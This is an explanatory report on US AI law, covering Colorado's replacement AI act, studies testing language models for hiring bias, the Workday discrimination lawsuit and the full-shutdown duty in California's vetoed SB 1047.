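Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the joint request on 27 April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, his order protects companies from investigation and penalties for alleged violations up to the fourteenth day after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. HR Dive adds that xAI was to seek that injunction, or amend its complaint, within 28 days of Colorado adopting implementing rules or a new law. Because all sides wanted the pause, Chung did not have to decide whether the law was constitutional.

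### What the 2026 law changed

The Colorado General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 26-189* soon afterward, on 12 May 2026, and Polis signed it two days later. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both the 2024 law and its replacement.

The new law applies to automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. This means the tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The new law drops the earlier law's duty of reasonable care and its impact assessments.

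| | SB 24-205 (never in force) | SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None in this law; other discrimination laws apply |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, data, limitations and bias evaluation | Uses, data categories, known limitations and risks, instructions, notice of updates |
| Developer's other disclosures | Public statement; report of discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days | None |
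| Deployer's internal work | Reasonable care, risk programme, annual impact assessment | Records kept for three years |
| Notice before a decision | Direct notice to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days; on request, correction of data and human review if commercially reasonable |
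| Chance to fix a violation | A defence for companies that find and fix it themselves and follow a recognised framework | Usually 60 days after a notice from the attorney general, until 2030 |

The phrase "commercially reasonable" could considerably weaken the right to human review. An employer that rejects 20,000 applicants a year may argue that it cannot afford to reconsider everyone who asks.

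The law also exempts most decisions by healthcare organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, but not their employment decisions. The hospital group would therefore have to explain the hiring tool to a rejected nurse.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new notice and documentation duties. The Colorado General Assembly gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, which isn't enough to investigate many companies.

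### What a frontier developer still owes

SB 26-189 has no compute or revenue threshold. A frontier developer's duties depend on how it sells its model and what it knows about its customers.

A consumer chatbot falls outside the law if nobody has contracted, marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in such decisions. The policy alone would not protect a developer whose sales staff pitched the chatbot to recruiters.

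That exclusion covers technology that communicates with consumers, so it may not apply to the access that the vendor buys for its hiring tool. The rules on components matter more there. A company that makes a component counts as a developer if it designs, markets or contracts for the component to be part of a covered tool, but not if the vendor builds the component into the tool without the company's actual knowledge. A frontier developer with many thousands of customers won't know what most of them are building, but it would struggle to claim that it didn't know about a hiring product if it had negotiated a contract to supply it.

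A frontier developer that the law does cover must give deployers the documents in the table and tell them about material updates within a reasonable time. Public release notes are enough if the developer also alerts each deployer directly. It must keep version identifiers, change logs and notices for at least three years. This is a modest burden for a company that already labels its model versions, but changing the model behind a hiring tool without telling deployers could be a violation.

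The developer must disclose known risks of discrimination but does not have to test for them. A developer that has tested its model and found a problem therefore has more to disclose than one that has not tested. This discourages testing, and New York City's publication rule creates a similar incentive.

The attorney general's draft rules would add some pressure from customers. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would require "midstream developers", such as a company that builds an application on other firms' large language models, to obtain the documentation for covered components and pass it on. The hiring vendor would have to ask the frontier developer for its documents and give them to the hospital group. If the frontier developer falls outside the law, however, those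 documents may not exist. A developer that withheld a required item would have to cite its legal authority for doing so, and trade secrecy would not excuse it from giving a usable explanation in another form.

### How the law divides liability

A rejected applicant can still sue under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, and SB 26-189 specifies that both developers and deployers may be liable. The court must allocate fault between them according to their relative responsibility.

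Suppose a court awards $500,000 to women whom the hiring tool unlawfully screened out, and finds the hospital group 60% at fault for its choice of cut-off and the vendor 40% at fault for the tool's design. The hospital group's share would be $300,000 and the vendor's $200,000. The vendor is liable only to the extent that the hospital group used the tool in a way the vendor had intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. If the vendor had sold the tool solely for scheduling shifts and the hospital group used it to reject applicants, the vendor would not be liable under this provision. A frontier developer that counts as a developer has the same protection.

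The two companies cannot shift these shares by contract. The law voids any clause that makes one company cover the other's liability for the other's own discriminatory acts, so the hospital group could not require the vendor to pay the group's $300,000 share. The law makes an exception for a developer that met its documentation duties and whose customer used the tool in an unintended way. Companies can still use insurance. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately.

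This may matter more to developers than the documentation rules. A large developer can no longer use its bargaining power to make a small customer pay the entire cost of a discrimination claim, so it has a financial reason to test models it sells for hiring or lending.

### The case for the change and what Colorado gave up

CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes support for the replacement as bipartisan. The objections to the 2024 law were partly constitutional and partly practical. Under that law, developers had to foresee discrimination by tools whose results they would rarely see, and deployers had to assess systems they had not built. The new law gives each company a task it can perform with the information it has.

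Supporters of the old law had wanted something more ambitious. Representative Manny Rutinel's campaign, Manny for Colorado, praised the old law in a press release, *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), for setting reasonable standards for transparency and accountability. Rutinel, like Rodriguez, later sponsored the replacement. Consumer groups have since turned to the implementing rules. In October, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay jointly asked for stronger ones.

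The best reason to regret the repeal is that an explanation to one person cannot reveal a pattern. A woman rejected by the hospital group may learn that she scored 64 and that her employment history counted against her, but not that the tool passed 100 of 200 men and only 70 of 200 women. The 2024 law would have required the hospital group to check for that gap every year, even if no one complained. Under the new law, the gap would be discovered only through a lawsuit, and few rejected applicants will have enough evidence to start one.

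### The rules and the lawsuit in late 2026

The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. His office issued a first draft on 11 August and an interim draft on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. With less than a month left, companies were still using the interim draft to prepare.

The most contested provision concerns when a tool has materially influenced a decision. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business federation. The draft would presume material influence whenever a tool's output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and it was consistent with the outcome. If a manager saw a low score, read the whole application and rejected the candidate for unrelated reasons, the rule would still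 presume that the score materially influenced the decision. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate tools.

The objection has some force, but the employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the manager independently reviewed substantial information. Without a presumption, an employer could claim that its manager would have made the same decision anyway, and a rejected applicant would have almost no way to prove otherwise. In New York City, most of the employers that replied to researchers said the city's law did not apply to them, which supports Colorado's approach.

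The Chamber also wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding.

Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that the lawsuit could delay the new law (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). On 8 October, Mills reported that the case was continuing and that enforcement remained suspended (*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the date by which companies must comply (*A view from DC*, 2026).

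xAI now has less to attack. The new text contains neither the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination nor the diversity exception, and those were the two targets of the federal government's equal protection claim. A free-speech challenge could still be directed at the documentation duty, on the theory that Colorado is compelling developers to describe their models' risks. That would be a harder case to win than the original one, because a statement of a product's known limitations is much further from political opinion than the answers of a chatbot.

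## 2024 to 2026: testing general-purpose models for bias

Colorado's new law requires some frontier developers to disclose known risks of discrimination but doesn't require them to test for such risks. Testing a general-purpose model is harder than testing a single hiring tool. The usual method is to show the model two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and compare its answers. Studies using this method have reached different conclusions about which groups the models favour. The legal pressure to test comes mostly from rules for employers and from a lawsuit against the software company Workday, and it reaches model developers through their customers.

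### Why a hiring-tool audit does not transfer

New York City's audit depends on a tool with one task, a record of who applied, and a way to tell who advanced. Unlike the hospital group in the earlier example, the frontier developer cannot supply any of these. One customer may use its model to score nurses, another to summarise bankers' résumés and a third to draft interview questions, each with its own instructions.

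Without the cut-off, the developer can measure a difference in scores but not the harm it causes. Suppose the model scores women one point lower than men with identical records. A woman who would have scored 71 now scores 70 and misses an interview, while a woman who would have scored 85 still gets one. The harm depends on how many applicants score close to 70, which only the hospital group can count.

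Results also change with the prompt, the instructions that a customer gives the model. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which language models favoured white over Hispanic applicants when writing hiring decisions. Acceptance rates varied across 820 versions of the prompt, so a developer that tests one version learns little about the others.

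Comparing candidates side by side adds another source of error, because a model may prefer whichever résumé it reads first. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and order preferences were as large as the demographic effects the auditors were trying to measure. If a test always put the man's résumé first, a preference for the first position would look like a preference for men. Testers can run every comparison in both orders or ask about each candidate separately.

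### How a paired-résumé test works

Economists have long sent employers fictitious applications that are identical except for the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this method to fourteen language models.

They started with about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

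The researchers then showed each model one candidate at a time. They prompted it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to give the candidate a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that chance variation between runs would not obscure the effect of the name.

Only the pairs with different answers show a gap between the two groups. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. Its answers were the same for both candidates in the other 22,628.

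gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If the name made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that, where b and c are the two counts:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 is significant at the conventional 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Because the four pairs for each job are not fully independent, the researchers also resampled whole job advertisements, and the result held.

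Whether 2.12 percentage points is a large gap depends on what share of candidates the model advances. If it advanced 50% of white-named candidates and 47.88% of Black-named ones, the impact ratio would be 0.96. If it advanced 5% and 2.88%, the same gap would give a ratio of 0.58, far below the four-fifths threshold. If a developer publishes only the gap, an employer can't tell whether the tool is likely to pass that rule of thumb.

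A name can suggest a person's income, education or citizenship as well as their race and sex, so the choice of names can affect what a test measures. Using many names reduces the risk that one unusual name skews the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex.

A paired test checks whether a model's output changes when only a sign of group membership, such as a name, changes. But real applicants differ in other ways too. A tool that deducts points for gaps in employment could pass a paired test on names and still have an impact ratio of 0.70 for women among real applicants. A developer's paired test therefore cannot replace the employer's audit.

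### Conflicting results from recent studies

Of the fourteen models, only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured white names. Its gap was somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment found among human recruiters at Fortune 500 companies. The newer models showed either no detectable racial gap or a preference for Black names, and most of them favoured women.

| Model | Racial gap, in percentage points | Gap between the sexes, in percentage points |
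|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None detected | None detected |

The largest racial gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names, was in a small Llama model from Meta. The test detected no racial gap in a larger Llama model released a few months later.

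Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text, first reversed the older bias and then reduced it. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any of the models were trained. They also used a single prompt, gave the models little information about each job and switched off the GPT-5 models' written reasoning. An employer that turns reasoning on could get different results.

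Keita and colleagues found a gap in the other direction, favouring men, when they asked models about pay. They took 2,484 anonymised résumés and wrote twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and Llama, estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

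Part of that gap comes from wording rather than the applicant's sex. The male versions also used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic", because the researchers wanted to imitate how people often describe men and women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, they varied these words separately from the name, title and pronouns. A male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one in the senior role. The male-coded words raised it in every case. Removing names from résumés would therefore leave much of this gap in place.

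The two studies can both be right, since a model could invite more women to interview and still suggest lower pay for them. But an auditor who checked only one of these outputs would reach opposite conclusions about which sex has the advantage, depending on which one they checked.

In a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, as summarised by Keita and colleagues, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context, and the gap in interview rates reached 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Another 2025 study, of about 361,000 résumés, found that a GPT model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. Separate averages by race and by sex could hide that pattern, which is a good reason to test combinations of the two, as New York City's audits do.

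A preference for Black or female applicants is no safer legally than a preference for white or male ones. Title VII protects people of every race and both sexes, so a white man whom a model rejected because of his name could also sue. A developer that overcorrects for bias against one group may create bias against another.

### What developers' own tests measure

Developers usually report bias tests in a system card, a document published with a new model. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results on BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Its questions describe two people from different groups and ask, for example, which of them is forgetful. Some versions leave out the information needed to answer, so the correct response is that it cannot be determined. Others include that information, to test whether the model follows the evidence when it contradicts a stereotype.

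The BBQ benchmark costs little to run and makes models easy to compare, but a good score is weak evidence about bias in hiring. The test doesn't involve a job, a ranking or a cut-off, and a model that has learned to answer "unknown" may still score similar résumés differently. Keita and colleagues cite research that found negligible bias in models' benchmark answers and much more in their advice on negotiating a salary.

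OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) comes closer to a paired test. It examines whether ChatGPT answers the same request differently when the user's name changes. However, the name in these tests is the user's own, whereas in hiring the user is an employer and the name is the applicant's.

A more useful disclosure for the hiring vendor would include paired results for scoring, ranking and summarising résumés, and the prompts used, so that the vendor could repeat the tests with its own instructions. The disclosure would still not show how the finished tool treats the hospital group's applicants.

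### Where testing is a duty and where it is evidence

New York City requires a recent bias audit before a covered hiring tool can be used. California and Illinois have since adopted rules that do not require an audit but create other reasons to test for bias.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Is a bias test compulsory? | How a test can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Yes, every year, by an independent auditor | The employer may not use the tool without one |
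| California's employment rules | Employers and their agents | No | Evidence in a discrimination case |
| California's privacy rules | Businesses that let a tool decide without human involvement | No, but they must assess risks in writing | Support for an exception to the right to opt out |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers | No | A chance to find an unlawful effect before a lawsuit does |
| California's Executive Order N-5-26 | State agencies | No | Support for a supplier's statement about its safeguards |

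California's employment rules took effect on 1 October 2025. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) presents them as clarifying existing law. They cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. Unlike New York City's law, they apply even if the tool's output carries little weight in the decision.

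The rules cover disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. According to Mayer Brown's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025), an employer can justify a disparate impact only by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The rules also prohibit discrimination through a proxy, meaning a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one.

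CalChamber's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1* quotes a clause that makes bias testing relevant evidence, along with its quality, how recent it is, its results and what the employer did about them. The absence of testing is relevant too. Mayer Brown, a law firm, calls testing an "affirmative defense", which overstates its effect, because an affirmative defence can defeat a claim by itself and the clause only makes testing relevant. An employer that tested its tool and fixed the problem it found has helped its case, but if it did nothing about the problem, the applicant's lawyer can use the test results against it.

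A lawyer interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* doubted that there were enough credible outside auditors and advised employers to check how their vendors test their own systems. A hiring vendor can answer questions about its own scoring software, but it will need the frontier developer's help with questions about the underlying model.

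Illinois takes a similar approach in HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act effective 1 January 2026. It prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, hiring, promotion and other employment decisions, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for those purposes. It also bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, as Mondaq's *California Adopts New Rules Expanding the FEHA's Reach to AI Tool Developers* notes in comparing the two states. HB 3773 does not require an audit, but employers cannot know whether they are complying unless they measure outcomes, because the law prohibits discriminatory effects.

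### California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) regulates automated decisions separately. Its rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements for automated decisions. The law firm Baker McKenzie says businesses must from then on tell people when they use the technology for significant decisions, let them opt out, give them information about how it reached a decision and allow appeals.

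These duties cover fewer tools than the employment rules. The CPPA told commenters it was targeting the higher-risk use of technology without human involvement. The privacy rules apply if the hospital group automatically rejects everyone who scores 70 or below. They probably do not apply if a manager with the authority to change the result properly reviews each application, though the employment rules still would.

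A business must also write a risk assessment of its covered uses. Unlike a bias audit, this does not require an outside auditor to calculate impact ratios. An employer does not have to let applicants opt out of a hiring tool if it uses the tool only to assess their ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception will want evidence that the tool works and does not discriminate unlawfully, which testing can provide.

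A company that supplies decision-making technology trained on personal information must give its business customers the facts they need for their own risk assessments. This rule clearly covers the hiring vendor. Whether it covers a frontier developer is less certain, because the developer supplies a general model that the vendor turns into a decision-making tool.

### Workday and the liability of vendors

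The most important test of vendors' liability is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and been rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggested that software had made the decision.

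Workday replied that federal discrimination laws bind employers, not software vendors. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting candidates. This applies whether the company uses people or software to perform that function.

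Lin illustrated the problem with a hypothetical tool that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. If the vendor knew about the screening and the employer did not, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the law applied to the vendor. She rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that the company finds workers for employers.

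The ruling depends on what the software does. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommended and rejected candidates, rather than applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". The hiring vendor in the earlier example fits that description fairly well. A frontier developer that only sells access to a model is further removed, since the hospital group delegated the screening to the vendor. A developer that sold its own recruiting agent and let it reject applicants would have a much weaker argument that the ruling doesn't apply to it.

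California's employment rules now contain a similar definition of an agent. Mondaq describes this as extending the state's discrimination law to developers of AI tools, while Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025) reports that the council left developers' liability to the legislature. Both accounts can be correct if the rules cover a developer that screens applicants for an employer but not one that only built a component.

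In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed the age claims against Workday to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court treated the use of Workday's recommendation system as a common policy, despite the company's objection that its tools affect applicants differently from one employer to the next.

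On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the plaintiffs' latest amendments (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants but let claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 continue (The Next Web, *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*). She also allowed applicants outside California to rely on the state's law because Workday had allegedly taken part in the misconduct from its California headquarters (Miller, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*, 2026). Several frontier developers are also based in California, so this reasoning could expose them to claims from across the country if a court found that they acted as agents.

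None of these rulings decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and says its tools assess applicants only on qualifications, not protected traits. Even if that is true, it does not rebut a disparate-impact claim, because qualifications can be distributed unevenly between groups.

The dispute is now largely about evidence. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse to certify classes that could include millions of applicants and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that for most of those people, there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the two filings. Two companies built the three features at issue, using different training data, and each customer decides whether to turn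 them on. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data that Workday and others produced does not contain it.

Workday also points out that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak, since most job applications fail with or without software. Comparing rejection rates for similar applicants would be better. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

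### Contracts and state purchasing

A developer that is not directly covered by any discrimination law may still accept duties in its contracts with customers. But a small vendor has little power to negotiate with a frontier developer and may have to accept its standard terms and published tests, while a large employer or government is better placed to demand more.

California's *Executive Order N-5-26*, which Newsom signed on 30 March 2026, gave two departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. Companies would attest to and explain their safeguards, including how they address models that "display harmful bias" or lack governance to reduce it.

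The order asks for recommendations that the state "may" incorporate into its contracts. It does not require testing, and a company could describe its policies without publishing any results. But a false or careless statement to a government customer carries legal risks, so a company that signed such a certification would have good reason to test first.

The order also called for recommendations on keeping state agencies from contracting with a company if a court has found that it unlawfully undermined civil liberties, including protection from discrimination. For a developer with large state contracts, losing them could cost more than the damages in a single hiring case.

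### What developers need to keep and provide

A developer's documentation should give the tested model version, the exact prompts, the names or other cues, the number of pairs, and the results for each group and combination of groups. It should also state which uses the developer did not test. A general statement such as "We evaluate our models for bias" would not help the hospital group show that it had taken care with a tool that scores nurses.

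Customers and auditors also need enough access to run their own tests. Gao and colleagues needed 48,048 requests per model to test for racial bias and 96,096 for sex bias. A developer's usage limits could block an experiment of that size, and its safety filters could flag thousands of nearly identical résumés as abuse. The developer can prevent both problems by providing test accounts with higher limits and the same settings as the live service.

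Logging is mainly the vendor's job, because the vendor knows which request belongs to which application. Its log should record when the tool scored an applicant, which model and prompt it used, what score it returned and whether a person changed the result. In a dispute like the one over Workday, neither side can easily establish whom the software screened without such records. The developer can help by returning a request number and the exact model version with every answer. It does not need to keep applicants' résumés, and doing so would create a privacy risk.

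California employers must keep data from automated decisions for at least four years, including data used to customise a system for them. If the developer fine-tunes a model on the hospital group's past hires, the hospital group will need to recover that training data later. It may also want to rerun a disputed application, which is impossible if the developer has retired the model. The state's rules do not clearly require anyone to preserve the model, so the hospital group would have to negotiate for that. Developers could archive the weights of retired versions and offer supervised access when a court or auditor needs it, which would cost far less than keeping every old version in service.

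## 2024: the shutdown duty in California's vetoed SB 1047

Bias rules affect frontier developers mostly through their customers, but California's SB 1047 would have bound them directly. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a model. Both houses passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His veto message did not mention the shutdown duty, but critics had attacked the duty for months, mainly over its possible effect on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

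Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill in February 2024. It applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of that computation, so no model yet met the threshold.

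### What the developer had to be able to stop

The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and shutting down every covered model and derivative that the developer controlled. Derivatives included plain copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned versions. The definition did not distinguish between customers' use and the company's own, so a developer that cut off the public but let its engineers keep using the model to write code would not have completed a full shutdown.

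The bill required the capability to exist before training began because a shutdown had to cover training itself. The bill did not define "promptly" or prescribe a shutdown method. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide that supporters produced, presents this as freedom for developers to choose their own approach. The bill also left unclear whether a shutdown that took a full day would have been quick enough. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year and might have decided that question.

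The duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, so a federal agency could apparently have bought a model on terms that kept the developer from switching it off.

### Stating the conditions in advance

The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol before training, an early form of what later laws call a safety framework. The protocol had to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown, and state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them. A commitment to shut the model down "if the risk becomes unacceptable" would probably have failed that test, while a commitment to shut it down if it copies its weights to a server outside the company might have passed.

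The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and confidential information, and show the attorney general the full version on request. The developer could revise the conditions later, which mattered because nobody knows before a training run exactly what the model will be able to do. Anthropic (2024) similarly argued in a July letter that a developer could not specify every pre-release test before starting a run that might last several months.

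No clause required a developer to shut its model down once the shutdown conditions in its protocol were met. But the developer had to ensure that the protocol was "implemented as written", so a company that ignored its own conditions would have had trouble claiming compliance. This gave developers a reason to write narrow conditions. The bill partly offset that incentive by making the quality of a company's protocol, compared with those of similar developers, relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care.

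A separate rule would have barred developers from offering a model to the public, or using it themselves for most purposes, if the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that discovered such a risk after release would presumably have had to withdraw the model, whatever its protocol said.

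The bill would have let the attorney general seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeated violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

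The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, even before any harm occurred. The 5 June version of the bill expressly allowed courts to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model's weights. Anthropic objected that deletion could destroy an asset that took enormous resources to create, and proposed keeping a minimal number of highly secured copies instead. The final text mentioned neither remedy, but it still allowed injunctions and any other relief a court considered appropriate. A judge might therefore have ordered a shutdown, but only after the attorney general had sued.

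The June version also came closer to giving a government official the power to order a shutdown. It would have required a new state agency to write guidance on which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. The final text dropped that provision.

### Harm from the shutdown itself

A developer carrying out a full shutdown would have had to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If the same model scored the hospital group's job applicants and helped an electricity company send out repair crews, a delay in restoring power might have counted as such a disruption, but a pause in hiring would not have.

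The bill didn't explain what the developer should do about such a risk. The developer could have warned the electricity company first or stopped that company's access last, although the bill's word "promptly" limited any delay. The developer would also have needed to know that the electricity company depended on the model, which is difficult to find out if the company bought its software from a vendor. Montana's original 2025 bill gave a similar planning task to the deployer, which is better placed to know what would fail.

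### The separate duty on computing clusters

SB 1047 also required the operators of large computing clusters to have a shutdown capability. A cluster counted if its machines had fast enough connections, could be used to train AI and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is roughly 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second each. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the bill's training threshold in under twelve days:

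10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

The duty would have applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator would have needed the ability to promptly shut down any resources being used to train or run models under the customer's control. It would also have had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and keep records for seven years. Penalties would have started at $50,000 and could have reached $10 million for related violations.

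This would have provided a backup if a developer could not or would not stop its own model. It was also less selective than the developer's switch, since it covered all the models the customer was running on those resources, including small ones. The operator did not have to state in advance when it would use the switch, and the clause on critical infrastructure applied only to developers.

CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, published a coalition letter arguing that the cluster rules would violate customers' privacy and security and drive them away from American cloud companies. The privacy complaint is stronger against the identity checks than against the switch, since an operator can cut off servers without reading what is on them. The letter also described a switch for use "in the event of an emergency", a phrase that was in the June version of the bill but not in the final text.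 Anthropic asked legislators to delete the whole cluster section, arguing that it duplicated federal requirements, but they kept it.

### How the amendments treated other people's copies

The original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined a full shutdown far more broadly. It covered all copies and derivatives of a model on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill defined "person" to include practically anyone outside government, so, read literally, it required a developer to be able to stop a copy running on a stranger's computer.

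| Version | What a full shutdown covered | Copies outside the developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | The model, with all copies and derivatives, on any person's computers | Included, on a literal reading |
| 5 June | The same, but only on computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator | Mostly excluded, along with copies obtained under a standard, non-negotiated licence |
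| Committee's proposal, 18 June | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controlled | Derivatives excluded; the wording on the model itself was ambiguous |
| Final text | Training, and the models and derivatives the developer controlled | Excluded |

The California Chamber of Commerce called the June exclusions hard to interpret and insufficient. The committee responded with a simpler definition, which let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of into the model. The committee also assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch".

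The committee also broadened the duty. Earlier versions had exempted any model whose developer could show, with a margin for safety, that the model lacked hazardous capabilities. The committee removed this exemption because developers had to claim it before training, when there was no model to test. Every covered model therefore needed a shutdown capability, but that capability had to shut down fewer copies.

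### Three cases under the final text

The shutdown duty is simplest to apply when only the developer serves the model. The developer keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, so it controls every copy, and the bill would have required it to be able to stop them all, including those on rented servers. If it rented a large enough cluster, the cluster's operator would also have needed to be able to stop the copies running there. The duty is harder to apply if another company hosts the model and sells access under its own contracts, because the bill did not define "controlled".

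Suppose the hiring vendor from the earlier example fine-tunes the model on past applications. If the fine-tuned model runs on the developer's servers, the developer controls it and should be able to stop it. If the vendor runs it from its own copy of the weights, the developer has no duty to stop it.

A customer would have become a developer with its own shutdown duty if it fine-tuned a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much computing would cost $30 million. At that price, a customer that spent $40 million would have met both thresholds, while one that spent $20 million would have fallen short of the computing threshold, leaving responsibility with the original developer.

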